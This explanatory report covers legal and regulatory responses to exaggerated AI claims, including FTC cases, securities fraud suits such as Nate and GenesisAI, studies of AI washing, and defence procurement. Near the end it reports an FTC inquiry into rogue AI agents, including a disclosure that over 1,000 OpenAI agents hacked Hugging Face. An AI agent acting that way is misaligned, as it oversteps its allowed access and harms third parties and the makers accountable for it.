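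The FTC listed these situations to explain why it was cancelling an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant had a feature that wrote customer reviews. In 2024, under the Biden administration, the FTC alleged that the feature's only likely use was to produce fake reviews, and Rytr agreed to stop offering it. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* notes that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

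In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, following President Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for a review of past orders that might burden AI innovation. The FTC concluded that Rytr's conduct fitted none of the three situations. Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material, and the review feature had an honest use, because a real customer might want a first draft to edit. The original complaint did not allege that anyone had published the reviews, or that Rytr had reason to know people were using them unlawfully. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had argued in his 2024 dissent that the theory behind the case would also condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters.

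The pencil comparison is not entirely convincing, because nobody has honest opinions about tens of thousands of purchases. A company whose records show a subscriber generating that many reviews might reasonably suspect fraud. But the FTC had not connected those records to actual fake reviews, which weakened its case.

The Rytr reversal leaves the rules on capability claims intact, because nobody accused Rytr of exaggerating what its software could do. In the reversal order, the FTC cited its DoNotPay case and promised to keep acting against companies that deceive customers about what their AI can do. Under the same administration, the agency also brought the Air AI case and announced the Workado and Cox settlements.

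### A proposed rule about what AI aims to do

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would extend deception beyond what an AI system can do to the goals its maker designed it to pursue. The FTC (2026) argued that AI companies may deceive customers if they alter a system's answers to serve undisclosed ideological goals. President Trump had ordered the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models, and the proposal singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act.

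The FTC's proposal, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), argues that AI companies have advertised, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer that current technology and resources allow. Customers rely on this, and the proposal cites a figure that more than 90% of the time they accept AI answers without checking them. On this view, a company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal breaks an implied promise, even if it does so to obey a state law. It could avoid deception by making clear that it puts other objectives ahead of those its customers would expect.

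A firm might sell software that ranks job applicants and adjust the rankings to reduce differences between racial groups, without telling the employers who use it. The FTC could treat this as deception under its proposed policy statement on AI accuracy, but it would not treat a chatbot's ordinary factual mistakes the same way. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the proposal as targeting companies that intentionally steer outputs, and a footnote in the proposal distinguishes this from errors caused by the technology's limits.

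The FTC's concern has some merit. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, points out that people now consult AI about money, law and medicine, and argues that the integrity of these systems is a consumer protection matter. A chatbot that secretly favoured its owner's investment products would plainly mislead someone who asked for neutral advice.

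Sayyed accepts that much but objects to how the FTC finds the implied promise. The advertising it quotes includes "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket", which he regards as puffery. Under the FTC's own 1983 test, the agency would need surveys or similar evidence for each company to show that customers take a specific promise from such slogans. The figure on unchecked answers does not supply that evidence, because a person can accept an answer without checking it and have no view about the goals of the model's training.

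He also thinks the proposal treats hidden objectives inconsistently. It acknowledges that AI systems pursue several objectives and that customers often expect this. It exempts some refusals and cybersecurity limits, but its examples of deceptive steering all concern goals such as equity or "left-wing ideology". Sayyed notes that a hidden safety refusal also steers a user away from what they asked for. He thinks the FTC should treat every hidden objective the same way, whatever its politics, and act only if it can show a specific customer expectation and a material departure from it. Otherwise, he warns, courts may conclude that the agency is policing viewpoints, which would raise First Amendment problems.

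Part of the dispute is about the word "accuracy". ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands both the term and how companies build AI systems. Sayyed gives the example of marriage advice, which has no single best answer to measure a chatbot against. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the FTC treats any attempt to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy. If face-recognition software makes more errors on women than on men, for example, correcting that bias may make it more accurate overall. The FTC itself had faulted IntelliVision for claiming equal performance across groups without evidence.

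The FTC's claim about state law looks weakest. The agency said that a law such as Colorado's is invalid to the extent that it conflicts with federal rules. But under the proposal, a company can avoid deception by disclosing what it has done, so it could comply with both by following Colorado's law and telling its customers. Sayyed adds that a policy statement is not binding and so could not override a state law. He also criticises the evidence that companies are secretly distorting answers, which he says consists of one news report about an employee's remarks. He suggests that an agency that demands a reasonable basis from advertisers should have one for its own policy.

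The FTC took comments on the proposal until July 31, 2026. Dropping it would not change the legal position of companies that advertise untested accuracy figures, since Sayyed and the FTC agree that the ordinary deception test already covers them.

### Lawsuits and self-regulation

Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but they can sue under state consumer protection laws. In *Landsheft v. Apple*, iPhone buyers sued over advertisements for AI features, including a more capable version of the Siri assistant, that were not available when they bought their phones. Under a settlement proposed in May 2026, Apple would pay $250 million, about 270 times what the FTC obtained from the three Active Listening firms. The difference is partly due to the number of people who buy iPhones. Even so, customer lawsuits may be a greater financial risk than FTC action for a large company that advertises features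 too early.

Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark and false advertising law. They have a strong reason to sue when a rival wins business with an invented figure, and they may have the technical staff to test the rival's product. However, private plaintiffs generally have to prove that a claim is false or misleading, while the FTC can rely on the vendor's lack of evidence for it. A competitor of Workado could have used the students' published results, but if nobody had tested the model on marketing copy, the competitor would have had to run that test itself.

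A cheaper route is the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body that reviews advertisements, often after a competitor complains. In April 2025 it recommended that Apple change or drop the words "available now" for AI features that had not all been ready when the phones went on sale. Apple disagreed with part of the decision but said it would comply. The division cannot fine anyone, but it can refer a company that ignores its recommendations to the FTC. The FTC then decides independently, and under its substantiation policy, approval from a self-regulator does not protect an advertiser from prosecution.

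In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority can tell a company to withdraw or change an advertisement. Like the FTC, it expects advertisers to hold evidence before making objective claims. In August 2026 it issued guidance on AI claims, titled *Regulating the illusion of intelligence in ads*.

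## When does an exaggerated AI claim become securities fraud?

Investors also act on what companies say about their AI, and American law protects them separately from customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investment markets, can sue a company or its executives. Federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges over the same statements, and investors can sue for their losses. All three must prove that someone made a false statement of fact or a misleading half-truth, and that it was material. A point is material if a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important when deciding whether to buy or sell.

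### Who must prove what

The other requirements depend on who brings the case:

| Who brings the case | State of mind | Investors' reliance on the claim | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, under Section 10(b) | Knowing or reckless | Not required | Not required |
| SEC, under Section 17(a)(2) | Negligence is enough | Not required | Not required |
| Prosecutors | Intent to defraud, beyond reasonable doubt | Not required | Not required |
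| Investors, under Section 10(b) | Knowing or reckless | Required, but courts often presume it | Required |

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 is the main ban on fraud in buying and selling securities. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 covers fraud by people who offer or sell them. Roughly speaking, an executive is reckless if they ignore an obvious danger that a statement will mislead investors, and negligent if they fail to take reasonable care.

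State of mind is the biggest difference between Section 10(b) and the FTC's advertising rules, which prohibit even a sincere claim if the company has no evidence for it. A founder who believes an untested accuracy figure may have deceived customers without defrauding investors under Section 10(b), but could still lose a negligence case under Section 17(a)(2).

Investors can prove reliance more easily when a company's shares trade on a large exchange. Few shareholders read a company's statements about its AI, but since 1988 the Supreme Court has let judges presume that the market price reflects important public information, and that anyone who bought at that price therefore relied on that information indirectly. Investors in a private start-up can't use this presumption and have to show what they were told.

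Investors must also show that the falsehood caused their loss, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2005. Suppose a lender's shares fall 20% on the day it admits that its AI misjudges borrowers, and interest rates jump the same day. Investors can recover only the part of the fall they can attribute to the admission.

A company can usually stay silent about its model's error rate without breaking the law. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a pure omission can't support a claim under the SEC's main antifraud rule. The company may be liable, however, if it boasts about the model's accuracy but leaves out a test the model failed.

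### The first AI cases

The SEC brought similar cases over other technologies before it turned to AI. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) compares the AI cases to those against Theranos, which secretly ran most of its blood tests on modified commercial machines, and Nikola, whose promotional video showed a truck that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill.

In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia claimed to use AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found that neither had the AI capabilities it advertised or adequate procedures for checking its marketing. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC brought both cases under the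 Investment Advisers Act, which allows penalties for careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones.

In June 2024 the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, an AI hiring start-up, with fraud. The agency's leaders at the time described one of its AI cases as "old school fraud using new school buzzwords".

Kubient, an advertising technology company, sold software called KAI that was supposed to detect when programs rather than people were viewing an ad. When the company first offered shares to the public, it told investors that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. According to the SEC's complaint of September 2024, the company had analysed no actual data. Quinn Emanuel reports that the former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Prosecutors described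 that case as accounting fraud, so the prison term doesn't show how a court would punish a false claim about AI alone.

### Nate

The case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, provides the most detailed account so far of how a start-up might deceive investors about its AI. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and what follows is the government's version.

Nate promised an app that would handle checkout on any shop's website. A user who found a pair of sneakers would tap "buy", and the app would choose the size, fill in the address and card details, and confirm the order. Saniger founded the company in 2018 and began looking for investors in spring 2019. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), he pitched an assistant "able to transact online without human intervention". He told one venture capital fund that an order took 10 seconds on average.

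Contractors, mostly in the Philippines, were placing the orders by hand. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, says there were hundreds of them and that the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". The indictment acknowledges that Saniger bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but alleges that the technology was never able to complete purchases consistently.

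An employee at one of the funds tried to check by making a test purchase, which appeared to work, and asking Saniger how often a human had to get involved "today". In February 2020 he replied that success ranged "from 93% to 97%", and was above 99% on the websites that mattered most to Nate's customers. He said the figures covered "the automation piece only" and assumed a user base that represented the entire world. A defence lawyer might use those conditions to argue that he was describing what the system could do in theory. The SEC argues that his answer implied most purchases needed no human, when people were completing virtually all of them. Within five weeks, two funds had each invested $4 million.

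Saniger also allegedly made investors' tests useless by keeping engineers on standby during demonstrations so that purchases would go through, and by giving staff the email addresses of potential investors so that they could quickly complete any orders those people later placed on their own. To discover this, a fund would have needed to see processing logs, or to place an order under a name that Nate didn't recognise and carefully time it.

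Nate opened the app to the public in July 2020 and raised about $34 million more by June 2021. That month, an employee confirmed to Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the new investors.

In the autumn of 2021, Nate began to automate a significant portion of its orders, but it used "bots", simple programs that work only on websites they have been trained on. Saniger had told investors that Nate did not use bots, and had warned in his pitch that they crash whenever a shop changes its site. By then Nate could have truthfully reported growing automation, but it would still have misled investors about how that automation worked. The SEC says that investors cared about the method because it indicated how easily Nate could expand to other shops.

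In June 2022 the news site The Information questioned whether Nate really used AI. The company failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023. By the SEC's count, it had raised more than $42 million, and its investors lost nearly all of it.

To prove fraud, the government needs evidence of what Saniger knew. It has the employee's message, and it alleges that engineers regularly told him the AI did not work. Prosecutors also say he restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees the figures were a "trade secret". A company might have a genuine reason to keep such figures from competitors, but it is harder to explain why most of Nate's own staff could not see them.

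The SEC has charged Saniger under both Section 10(b) and Section 17(a). Parts of Section 17(a) require only negligence, so the SEC can still win on those even if it cannot prove that he knew the claims were false or was reckless about them. Prosecutors cannot rely on negligence for their two charges, securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison.

MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported his not-guilty plea in December 2025 and his release on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain. As of June 2026, the criminal court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a conference for November 5. Quinn Emanuel describes the case as the first AI disclosure case to head toward trial instead of a settlement. A trial would test the government's evidence and show how a jury understands phrases such as "without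 human intervention". But a conviction on these facts would settle little about milder exaggerations, because the gap between 93% and zero is so large.

### Forecasts and warnings

GenesisAI, a Miami start-up, ran an online marketplace for AI models that launched in 2022 with about 35 models available. In its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2026), the SEC challenged the company's claims about demand. A slide from 2019 forecast that revenue would reach $250 million in 2024. Actual revenue that year was about $40,000, mostly from a bulk email tool that the company had also used to reach new investors.

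GenesisAI's chief executive, Archil Cheishvili, set the company's valuation himself, raising it from $7.5 million in 2019 to $204 million in 2022. The company's "over 25 partnerships" were non-binding memoranda, and its 2,600 registered users were people who had filled in a form. More than 4,000 investors, mostly members of the public, put in over $5.3 million, an average of roughly $1,300 each.

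Because the SEC charged only negligence, it did not have to show that Cheishvili disbelieved his forecast, only that he should have known he had no reasonable basis for it, since no customer had committed to pay anything. In the SEC's view, the slide's note that the forecast was "not guaranteed" did not excuse it. This standard resembles the FTC's requirement that advertisers have evidence for a claim before they advertise it, except that it applies to a prediction.

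The case settled in August 2026. Cheishvili would pay a $50,000 penalty, $50,000 in repaid profits and about $9,000 in interest, subject to the court's approval, according to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026). The total is about 2% of what investors put in. Neither the company nor Cheishvili admitted the allegations.

A large listed company facing a lawsuit from investors would have had a better defence. Congress protected many forecasts in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 because it worried that companies would otherwise stop discussing their plans. A company is not liable for a statement that it identifies as a forecast and accompanies with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even if the warnings are inadequate, investors must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Many courts treat these as separate defences, so adequate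 warnings may protect a forecast that the speaker did not believe.

GenesisAI could not use this protection. The Act applies only to lawsuits by private investors against companies that file regular reports with the SEC. It also excludes initial public offerings, when investors have the least history to go on. Even where the Act applies, "not guaranteed" probably wouldn't count as a meaningful warning, because it doesn't identify anything that might go wrong.

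The protection also doesn't cover statements about the present. If a company says its AI already approves most loans, adding a warning won't turn the statement into a prediction.

A warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In May 2026 a federal appeals court accepted this in a case about Gap's plus-size clothing, but refused to hold companies liable every time, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). Every clothing shop sometimes misjudges its market, so no reasonable investor would have read Gap's warning as a promise that Gap had not. By that reasoning, an AI company could probably warn that its "models may make errors" even though they already do. It would have a weaker defense if it warned that a model "could" fail in a recession after its staff had seen the model fail in one.

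### "Magical" AI

Upstart uses AI to match borrowers with banks and credit unions. Its business began to suffer in 2021 as pandemic stimulus payments ended and interest rates rose. Investors sued, alleging that the company had exaggerated how good and reliable its AI model was. The suit gave a court the chance to decide which of Upstart's statements were factual claims and which were puffery.

In September 2023 Judge Algenon Marbley dismissed some of the investors' claims against Upstart and let others proceed. Mealey's (2023) reports that he treated statements that the AI had "magical" abilities and would "shine" in risky times as puffery. But Upstart had also claimed that in such times its AI would approve more applicants and offer cheaper loans than traditional lending systems. The judge held that this was verifiable, so investors could sue over it. An analyst could check the claim by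 running the same applications through both kinds of system and comparing the approvals and interest rates.

Upstart helped the investors' case by naming two measures and a rival for comparison. More specific claims therefore carry more legal risk, although they are also the ones investors can use. This could push cautious companies toward vague praise, which would make products harder to compare.

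At this early stage, courts assume that the investors' factual allegations are true and ask whether they would add up to a violation, so the judge had not decided that the claim was false. In August 2024 he refused to reconsider his ruling. Upstart had argued that the investors' case failed because they did not meet one part of the test for intent, but according to Mealey's *Judge Won’t Rethink Partial Dismissal Of Stock Drop Suit* (2024), he held that no single factor was decisive.

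Investors would also have to separate the effect of the AI claims from that of higher interest rates, which hurt many lenders. This would be especially difficult because Upstart had claimed that its model would cope well when rates rose. If that claim was false, the rate rise may have both damaged the business and exposed the exaggeration.

Other judges have dismissed entire cases. Barnes & Thornburg's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* describes an AI-washing suit that a federal court in California dismissed because the company's statements were either forward-looking or puffery.

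An investor filed a newer lawsuit against Upstart in April over what the company had said about its model's accuracy and its effect on revenue (Perera, 2026, *Upstart Misled Investors On AI Model's Accuracy, Suit Alleges*). Investors allege that a version called Model 22 overreacted to bad economic news and so approved too few loans. If they are right, the model's mistakes included turning away good borrowers, which would not show up in a count of unpaid loans.

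### What the lawsuit figures measure

Investors are filing more of these suits. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks them with Stanford Law School, counted 15 AI-related class actions in federal courts in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and 7 in 2023.

The AI suits made up 13% of securities class actions of the main types in the first half of 2026 but 73% of "disclosure dollar losses", or $385 billion out of $529 billion. Cornerstone calculates these losses by taking a company's market value on the trading day before the end of the period in which investors say it misled them, then subtracting its value on the trading day after the period ends. A company worth $50 billion before it admits a problem and $40 billion afterwards has a disclosure loss of $10 billion.

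The measure counts the whole fall, whatever caused it. If the same company also lost its biggest customer that day, the full $10 billion would still count. Cornerstone warns that the figure does not indicate liability or potential damages, so the 73% does not mean that false claims about AI cost investors $385 billion.

A few very large companies also account for most of the total. Cornerstone classes nine of the period's suits as "mega" filings, with losses of at least $5 billion each. Three of the nine were AI-related, and they accounted for about $374 billion, which is 83% of the $450 billion lost across the nine and 97% of all the AI losses. Excluding those three suits, AI cases account for only about 7% of the period's losses. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor and former SEC commissioner, says in Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half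 of 2026* (2026) that "a small number of high-impact matters" can influence the trends.

Not all of these lawsuits are about exaggerated capabilities. Cornerstone counts suits against companies that develop AI, use it or make products for AI infrastructure, as long as the allegations relate to AI. Of the 15 suits, seven concerned the development of AI and six concerned data centres or hardware. A suit could be counted because a company hid delays in building a data centre, even if the company never said anything about what AI can do. Investors have also sued Oracle for allegedly misrepresenting the impact of AI-related revenue growth, which is a dispute about business results. The number of suits about exaggerated capabilities must be smaller than 15, but Cornerstone does not count them separately.

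Most of the 15 will probably end without a finding on whether the technology worked. Juries reached verdicts in only three securities class actions of any kind in the first half of 2026, and those were the first trials since 2024. Settlements are more common but slow. *Securities Class Action Trends* (Brien, De Jarnette et al., 2026) cites a median of 3.7 years from filing to settlement, so a suit filed in mid-2026 that settles would typically do so in early 2030. It also reports that the median Section 10(b) settlement in the first half of 2026 was worth 5.4% of a standard estimate of investors' potential losses.

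## How common is overclaiming, and does enforcement deter it?

Nobody knows what share of companies exaggerate their AI capabilities. Enforcement cases are a poor guide, because regulators discover only some false claims and pursue fewer still. Researchers therefore compare what companies say about AI with the evidence that real AI work tends to leave, such as patents, job titles and spending.

The San Francisco Fed's *AI Hype or Reality?* reports that executives mentioned AI in more than five times as many sentences on quarterly earnings calls with investors after ChatGPT's release as before it. This increase alone doesn't show that companies exaggerated, since many also began to use more AI.

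### Talk and hiring at American companies

Boyuan Li's *AI Washing* (2025), not to be confused with the consumer study of almost the same name, covers 721 listed American companies from 2016 to mid-2024. Li measured how much companies talked about AI by counting AI terms in executives' prepared remarks on earnings calls, then used ChatGPT to keep only passages about current, in-house AI work that required staff with AI skills. Li measured what companies did by using employees' résumés to calculate the share of each company's positions that involved AI.

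Companies that talked more about AI tended to employ more AI staff later, largely because certain kinds of company, such as bigger ones, did more of both. When Li compared each company with itself over time, an increase in talk did not predict more AI staff over the next two years, although it had before 2019.

Executives may exaggerate their use of AI to raise the share price. Share prices rose in the days around an earnings announcement when executives talked more about AI, whereas actual AI staffing had no such effect. After ChatGPT's launch, chief executives whose wealth depended heavily on the share price increased their AI talk much more than those with little at stake, but their companies added few or no extra AI staff.

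This is evidence of a gap between what companies say and what they do, but it doesn't show how many companies exaggerated. Li also left out information and technology companies to study businesses that use AI rather than sell it, so the results are weak evidence about AI vendors. Even a company with fifty data scientists can advertise a false accuracy figure.

### Text, images and video at Chinese companies

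Wen and Guo (2026) label 12.4% of the observations in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* as AI washing. The data cover 4,892 companies listed in mainland China between 2019 and mid-2025. Each of the 88,412 observations is one company's disclosures in one quarter, so a company that exaggerated for a whole year would count four times.

Their detector extracts specific AI claims from a company's reports, finds related images and video from the company, and checks whether these support or contradict each claim. It also analyzes patents, job advertisements, research spending and purchases of computing equipment.

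In one example, a manufacturer said it had "fully deployed" AI on all 12 of its production lines to spot defects, with 99.7% accuracy. The company's video showed an inspector checking the parts the system had flagged. The company had filed no AI patents in two years and advertised no AI jobs, and the detector gave it a risk score of 87 out of 100.

That score may be unfair. A factory can fully deploy a defect detector and still have a person check what it flags. It can also buy the system from a supplier, and then it would need no patents and perhaps no AI specialists. Such measures generally have this weakness, which probably grows as more companies rent AI models instead of building them. Li tried to exclude outsourced AI, but the filter works only if executives mention the outsourcing.

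The opposite error is also possible. Nate, the shopping app whose founder faces fraud charges, bought AI technology and hired data scientists, but prosecutors say it automated almost no purchases. A study based on staffing could have counted Nate as following through on its AI claims.

There is also reason to doubt the 12.4% figure itself. Wen and Guo first selected cases in which a company was in the top quarter of its industry for talking about AI but in the bottom quarter for investing in it. This produced 21,847 candidates. Only about 22,100 observations can be in the top quarter for talk, so nearly 99% of the heaviest talkers would have to be among the lightest investors. That is hard to believe, especially as Li found that American companies that talked more about AI also tended to employ more AI staff.

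Six experts then reviewed 6,000 of the candidates and 2,000 other observations. The final dataset has 10,972 positive labels, so at least 2,972 did not come from the experts' review. China's securities regulator had confirmed violations in only 1,247 of the observations, or 1.4%. The true rate could be well above that, because regulators miss violations, but the study is weak evidence for a rate of 12.4%.

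A detector trained on these labels inherits their mistakes. Wen and Guo estimate that 87.6% of the positive labels are correct, and that 89.1% of the detector's alarms match a positive label. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, only about 78% of the alarms are correct. The detector also uses much of the same investment information as the labelling rule, so it may score well partly by reconstructing the rule.

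Wen and Guo acknowledge some of these problems. Of the detector's false alarms, 41% involved young companies with sincere ambitions and little to show for them yet. Of the cases it missed, 38% involved companies that had made their diagrams and videos match their false claims. Wen and Guo recommend using the detector to decide which cases a person should examine, not to trigger penalties automatically.

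A companion study, *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026), used different measures. It scored companies' AI talk by combining the frequency of AI terms in financial reports with an AI model's rating of how exaggerated their investor slides looked, then compared that score with an index of patents, AI assets on the balance sheet and the pay of technical staff. As in the United States, talk did not predict later investment, and the gap between talk and action was wider at companies that had trouble raising money. The agreement between the two Chinese studies is weak confirmation, because the same two researchers wrote both and used data from the same stock market.

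### Do penalties outweigh the gains?

Measuring deterrence requires knowing how many companies would have exaggerated without enforcement. Li's data can't show this because they end a few months after the SEC's first AI cases in March 2024.

The fines look small compared with the money involved. Workado paid nothing, GenesisAI's chief executive agreed to pay about 2% of what investors had put in, and Air AI and its owners were to pay about 0.3% of what the FTC says their customers lost.

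Suppose a seller gains $1 million from a false claim, has a one in ten chance of getting caught, and keeps the money either way. The fine would have to exceed $10 million to make the claim unprofitable on average. At GenesisAI's ratio, the fine would be about $20,000, an expected loss of only about $2,000.

Fines aren't the only penalty, however. Nate's founder could go to prison if a jury convicts him, and Air AI's owners accepted a ban on selling business opportunities. Founders also don't usually keep all the money their companies raise, so their personal gain from a false claim may be much smaller than the total raised. For many executives, the prospect of prison or a ruined career probably matters more than a fine.

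Larger fines would not always deter overclaiming, because some defendants, like Air AI, cannot pay them. A company close to failing may have the strongest reason to exaggerate and the least to lose if a regulator catches it.

Some investors also penalise overclaiming. Li found that funds specialising in AI tended to avoid companies that talked about AI without employing AI staff. Wen and Guo found that in China, long-term investors who often visited companies in person reduced their holdings in those with a large gap between what they said about AI and what they invested in it. But these investors have access and expertise that a school district or a small business lacks.

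### A simulation of inspections

The most specific figures on deterrence come from *The Spillover Effects of Peer AI Rinsing on Corporate Green Innovation* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a market of 200 firms and 1,000 customers. In each period, a firm either invests in real AI or saves money by advertising AI without investing in it. Customers gradually learn which products disappoint them. Without regulation, the share of firms that exaggerate rises from 10% to about 45%.

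The researchers then added an inspection every ten periods. A firm caught exaggerating loses half of that period's profits and has to disclose the violation. The share of firms that exaggerate falls to 28%.

Both percentages are outputs of the model. Nobody observed real companies becoming more honest after an inspection, and the 45% does not estimate how many real companies exaggerate. The result depends on assumptions such as how much money exaggeration saves. When Li and colleagues raised that saving from 30% to 50%, the unregulated share rose to 53%.

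The simulation also suggests that fines are less effective than some other remedies. A firm with steady profits would lose only about 5% of them over time even if it were caught at every inspection, so the requirement to disclose violations may explain much of the effect. A blacklist that damaged exaggerators' reputations cut their share to 12%, and combining it with inspections and better-informed customers cut it to 8%.

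These comparisons are unreliable, though. When customers learn 50% faster, the share falls to 18% in one part of the paper but only to 33% in another. The model shows how publicity might strengthen enforcement, but a regulator can't use its percentages to decide how many inspections to carry out.

### Who faces charges

Most of the companies in the FTC and SEC cases described so far are small. Many, such as Workado and Air AI, made their claims to other businesses or to people hoping to start one. Larger companies, such as Apple and Upstart, have more often faced private lawsuits.

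Enforcement cases against small companies do not show that they exaggerate more than large ones. Regulators have limited staff, and it is much easier to prove that a product does not exist than that a sophisticated model is slightly less reliable than its maker suggests. A large developer can usually point to some test that supports its claim and can afford a long legal fight. A start-up with no tests has a strong reason to settle.

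### The inquiry into frontier developers

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential risks to consumers. The investigation has little to do with ordinary overclaiming. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency had opened it that summer.

Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes the probe as the first official American regulatory action to examine rogue AI agents. According to Constantin's *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that more than 1,000 of its agents had hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face. An FTC official told Reuters that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had concerns about the companies before the incident.

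The worry here is that AI systems did harmful things their makers had failed to prevent, which is very different from a product doing less than advertised. But the two can overlap, because a company that tells customers its safeguards are reliable is making a capability claim and needs evidence for it, just as it would for an accuracy figure.

The FTC may be looking for such claims. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency could use these materials to compare what the companies advertised with what their own records show. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the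 FTC", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That lawsuit is closer to a conventional overclaiming case because it concerns what the company told customers about its product.

In the latest reported step, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the spokesperson did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

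The FTC has not said which products or statements its inquiry covers, and what the public knows about the contents of the October 14 demands comes from an unnamed source. The agency also plans to seek information from METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models. These steps do not mean the FTC has found a violation.

The politics of the inquiry may affect whether it deters overclaiming. Anthropic had warned prospective investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi writes that the focus on the company appears to confirm this. If companies believe that their relations with the government determine who gets investigated, they have less reason to expect careful claims to protect them.

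Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors on the day of the testimony demands. In a public offering, shareholders could also sue over misleading claims about its models, and Anthropic would not have the usual legal protection for forecasts.

### Honest sellers and late cases

Enforcers argue that prosecuting fraud also protects honest companies. When prosecutors announced the charges against Nate's founder, they said such deception diverts money from legitimate start-ups and makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs.

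Li and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that Chinese companies obtained fewer green technology patents when others in their industry made more vague statements about AI. But industries differ in many other ways that affect patents, and a vague statement about future plans is not necessarily false.

Critics object that these cases come too late and miss the claims that influence policy. The SEC's case over GenesisAI's 2019 revenue forecast did not settle until 2026. Consumer protection cases can be faster, but the FTC's final order against Workado came a year after the company stopped making its accuracy claim. A government that relied on a claim like these could have signed a contract or passed a law long before the case ended.

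Some influential claims may never lead to a case. When a developer tells legislators that its next model will transform medicine, or that a proposed safety rule is technically impossible to follow, it is not selling them a product or shares, so the advertising and securities laws used against Workado and GenesisAI would usually not apply.

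## How do inflated claims affect what armed forces buy?

Armed forces can check a vendor's claims better than most buyers can. They own test ranges, employ engineers and can refuse to order a weapon in quantity until soldiers have tried it. Their main safeguard is the operational test, in which ordinary users operate a system under realistic conditions. An inflated claim can still affect a purchase if the buyer commits money before that test, skips it, or keeps the results from people who need them.

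### From a need to a fielded weapon

An army might want a small drone to find enemy vehicles, and a vendor might offer one whose AI "recognises 40 types of vehicle, even under jamming". An officer who likes the pitch writes 40 types into the requirement, the document that sets out what the army needs. Rivals whose drones recognise 25 types can no longer compete, although the soldiers may care about only six. Nobody has asked what kind of jamming the vendor means.

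*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines how agencies wrote such requirements for 13 AI purchases, four of them military. Vendors sometimes supplied AI that the agency had never specified a need for, though GAO's examples, such as maintenance software that came with a chatbot, are civilian. The Pentagon first funded Maven, a programme that uses AI to find possible targets in imagery, without well-defined requirements in order to get new capabilities quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to account for their weekly deliveries. An exaggerated claim is hard to challenge under a contract like that, because the vendor never promised anything measurable.

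The next step is a demonstration, in which the vendor's own staff may fly the drone over an open field on a clear day. This can be staged as easily as a software company's launch video. The army would learn more from a flight over a forest in the rain with a jammer running. In July 2025, the US Navy showcased the Pentagon's leading drone boats in a test off California. One boat stalled, and another hit it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported. The accident embarrassed the manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, but the Navy learned more from it than it would have from a faultless run in an empty harbour.

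The buyer then has to choose a type of contract. The Pentagon can use an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most federal purchasing rules and can attract companies that don't usually sell to the government. In July 2025 it signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, worth up to $200 million each. GAO has warned that this type of agreement risks being less accountable and transparent than an ordinary contract.

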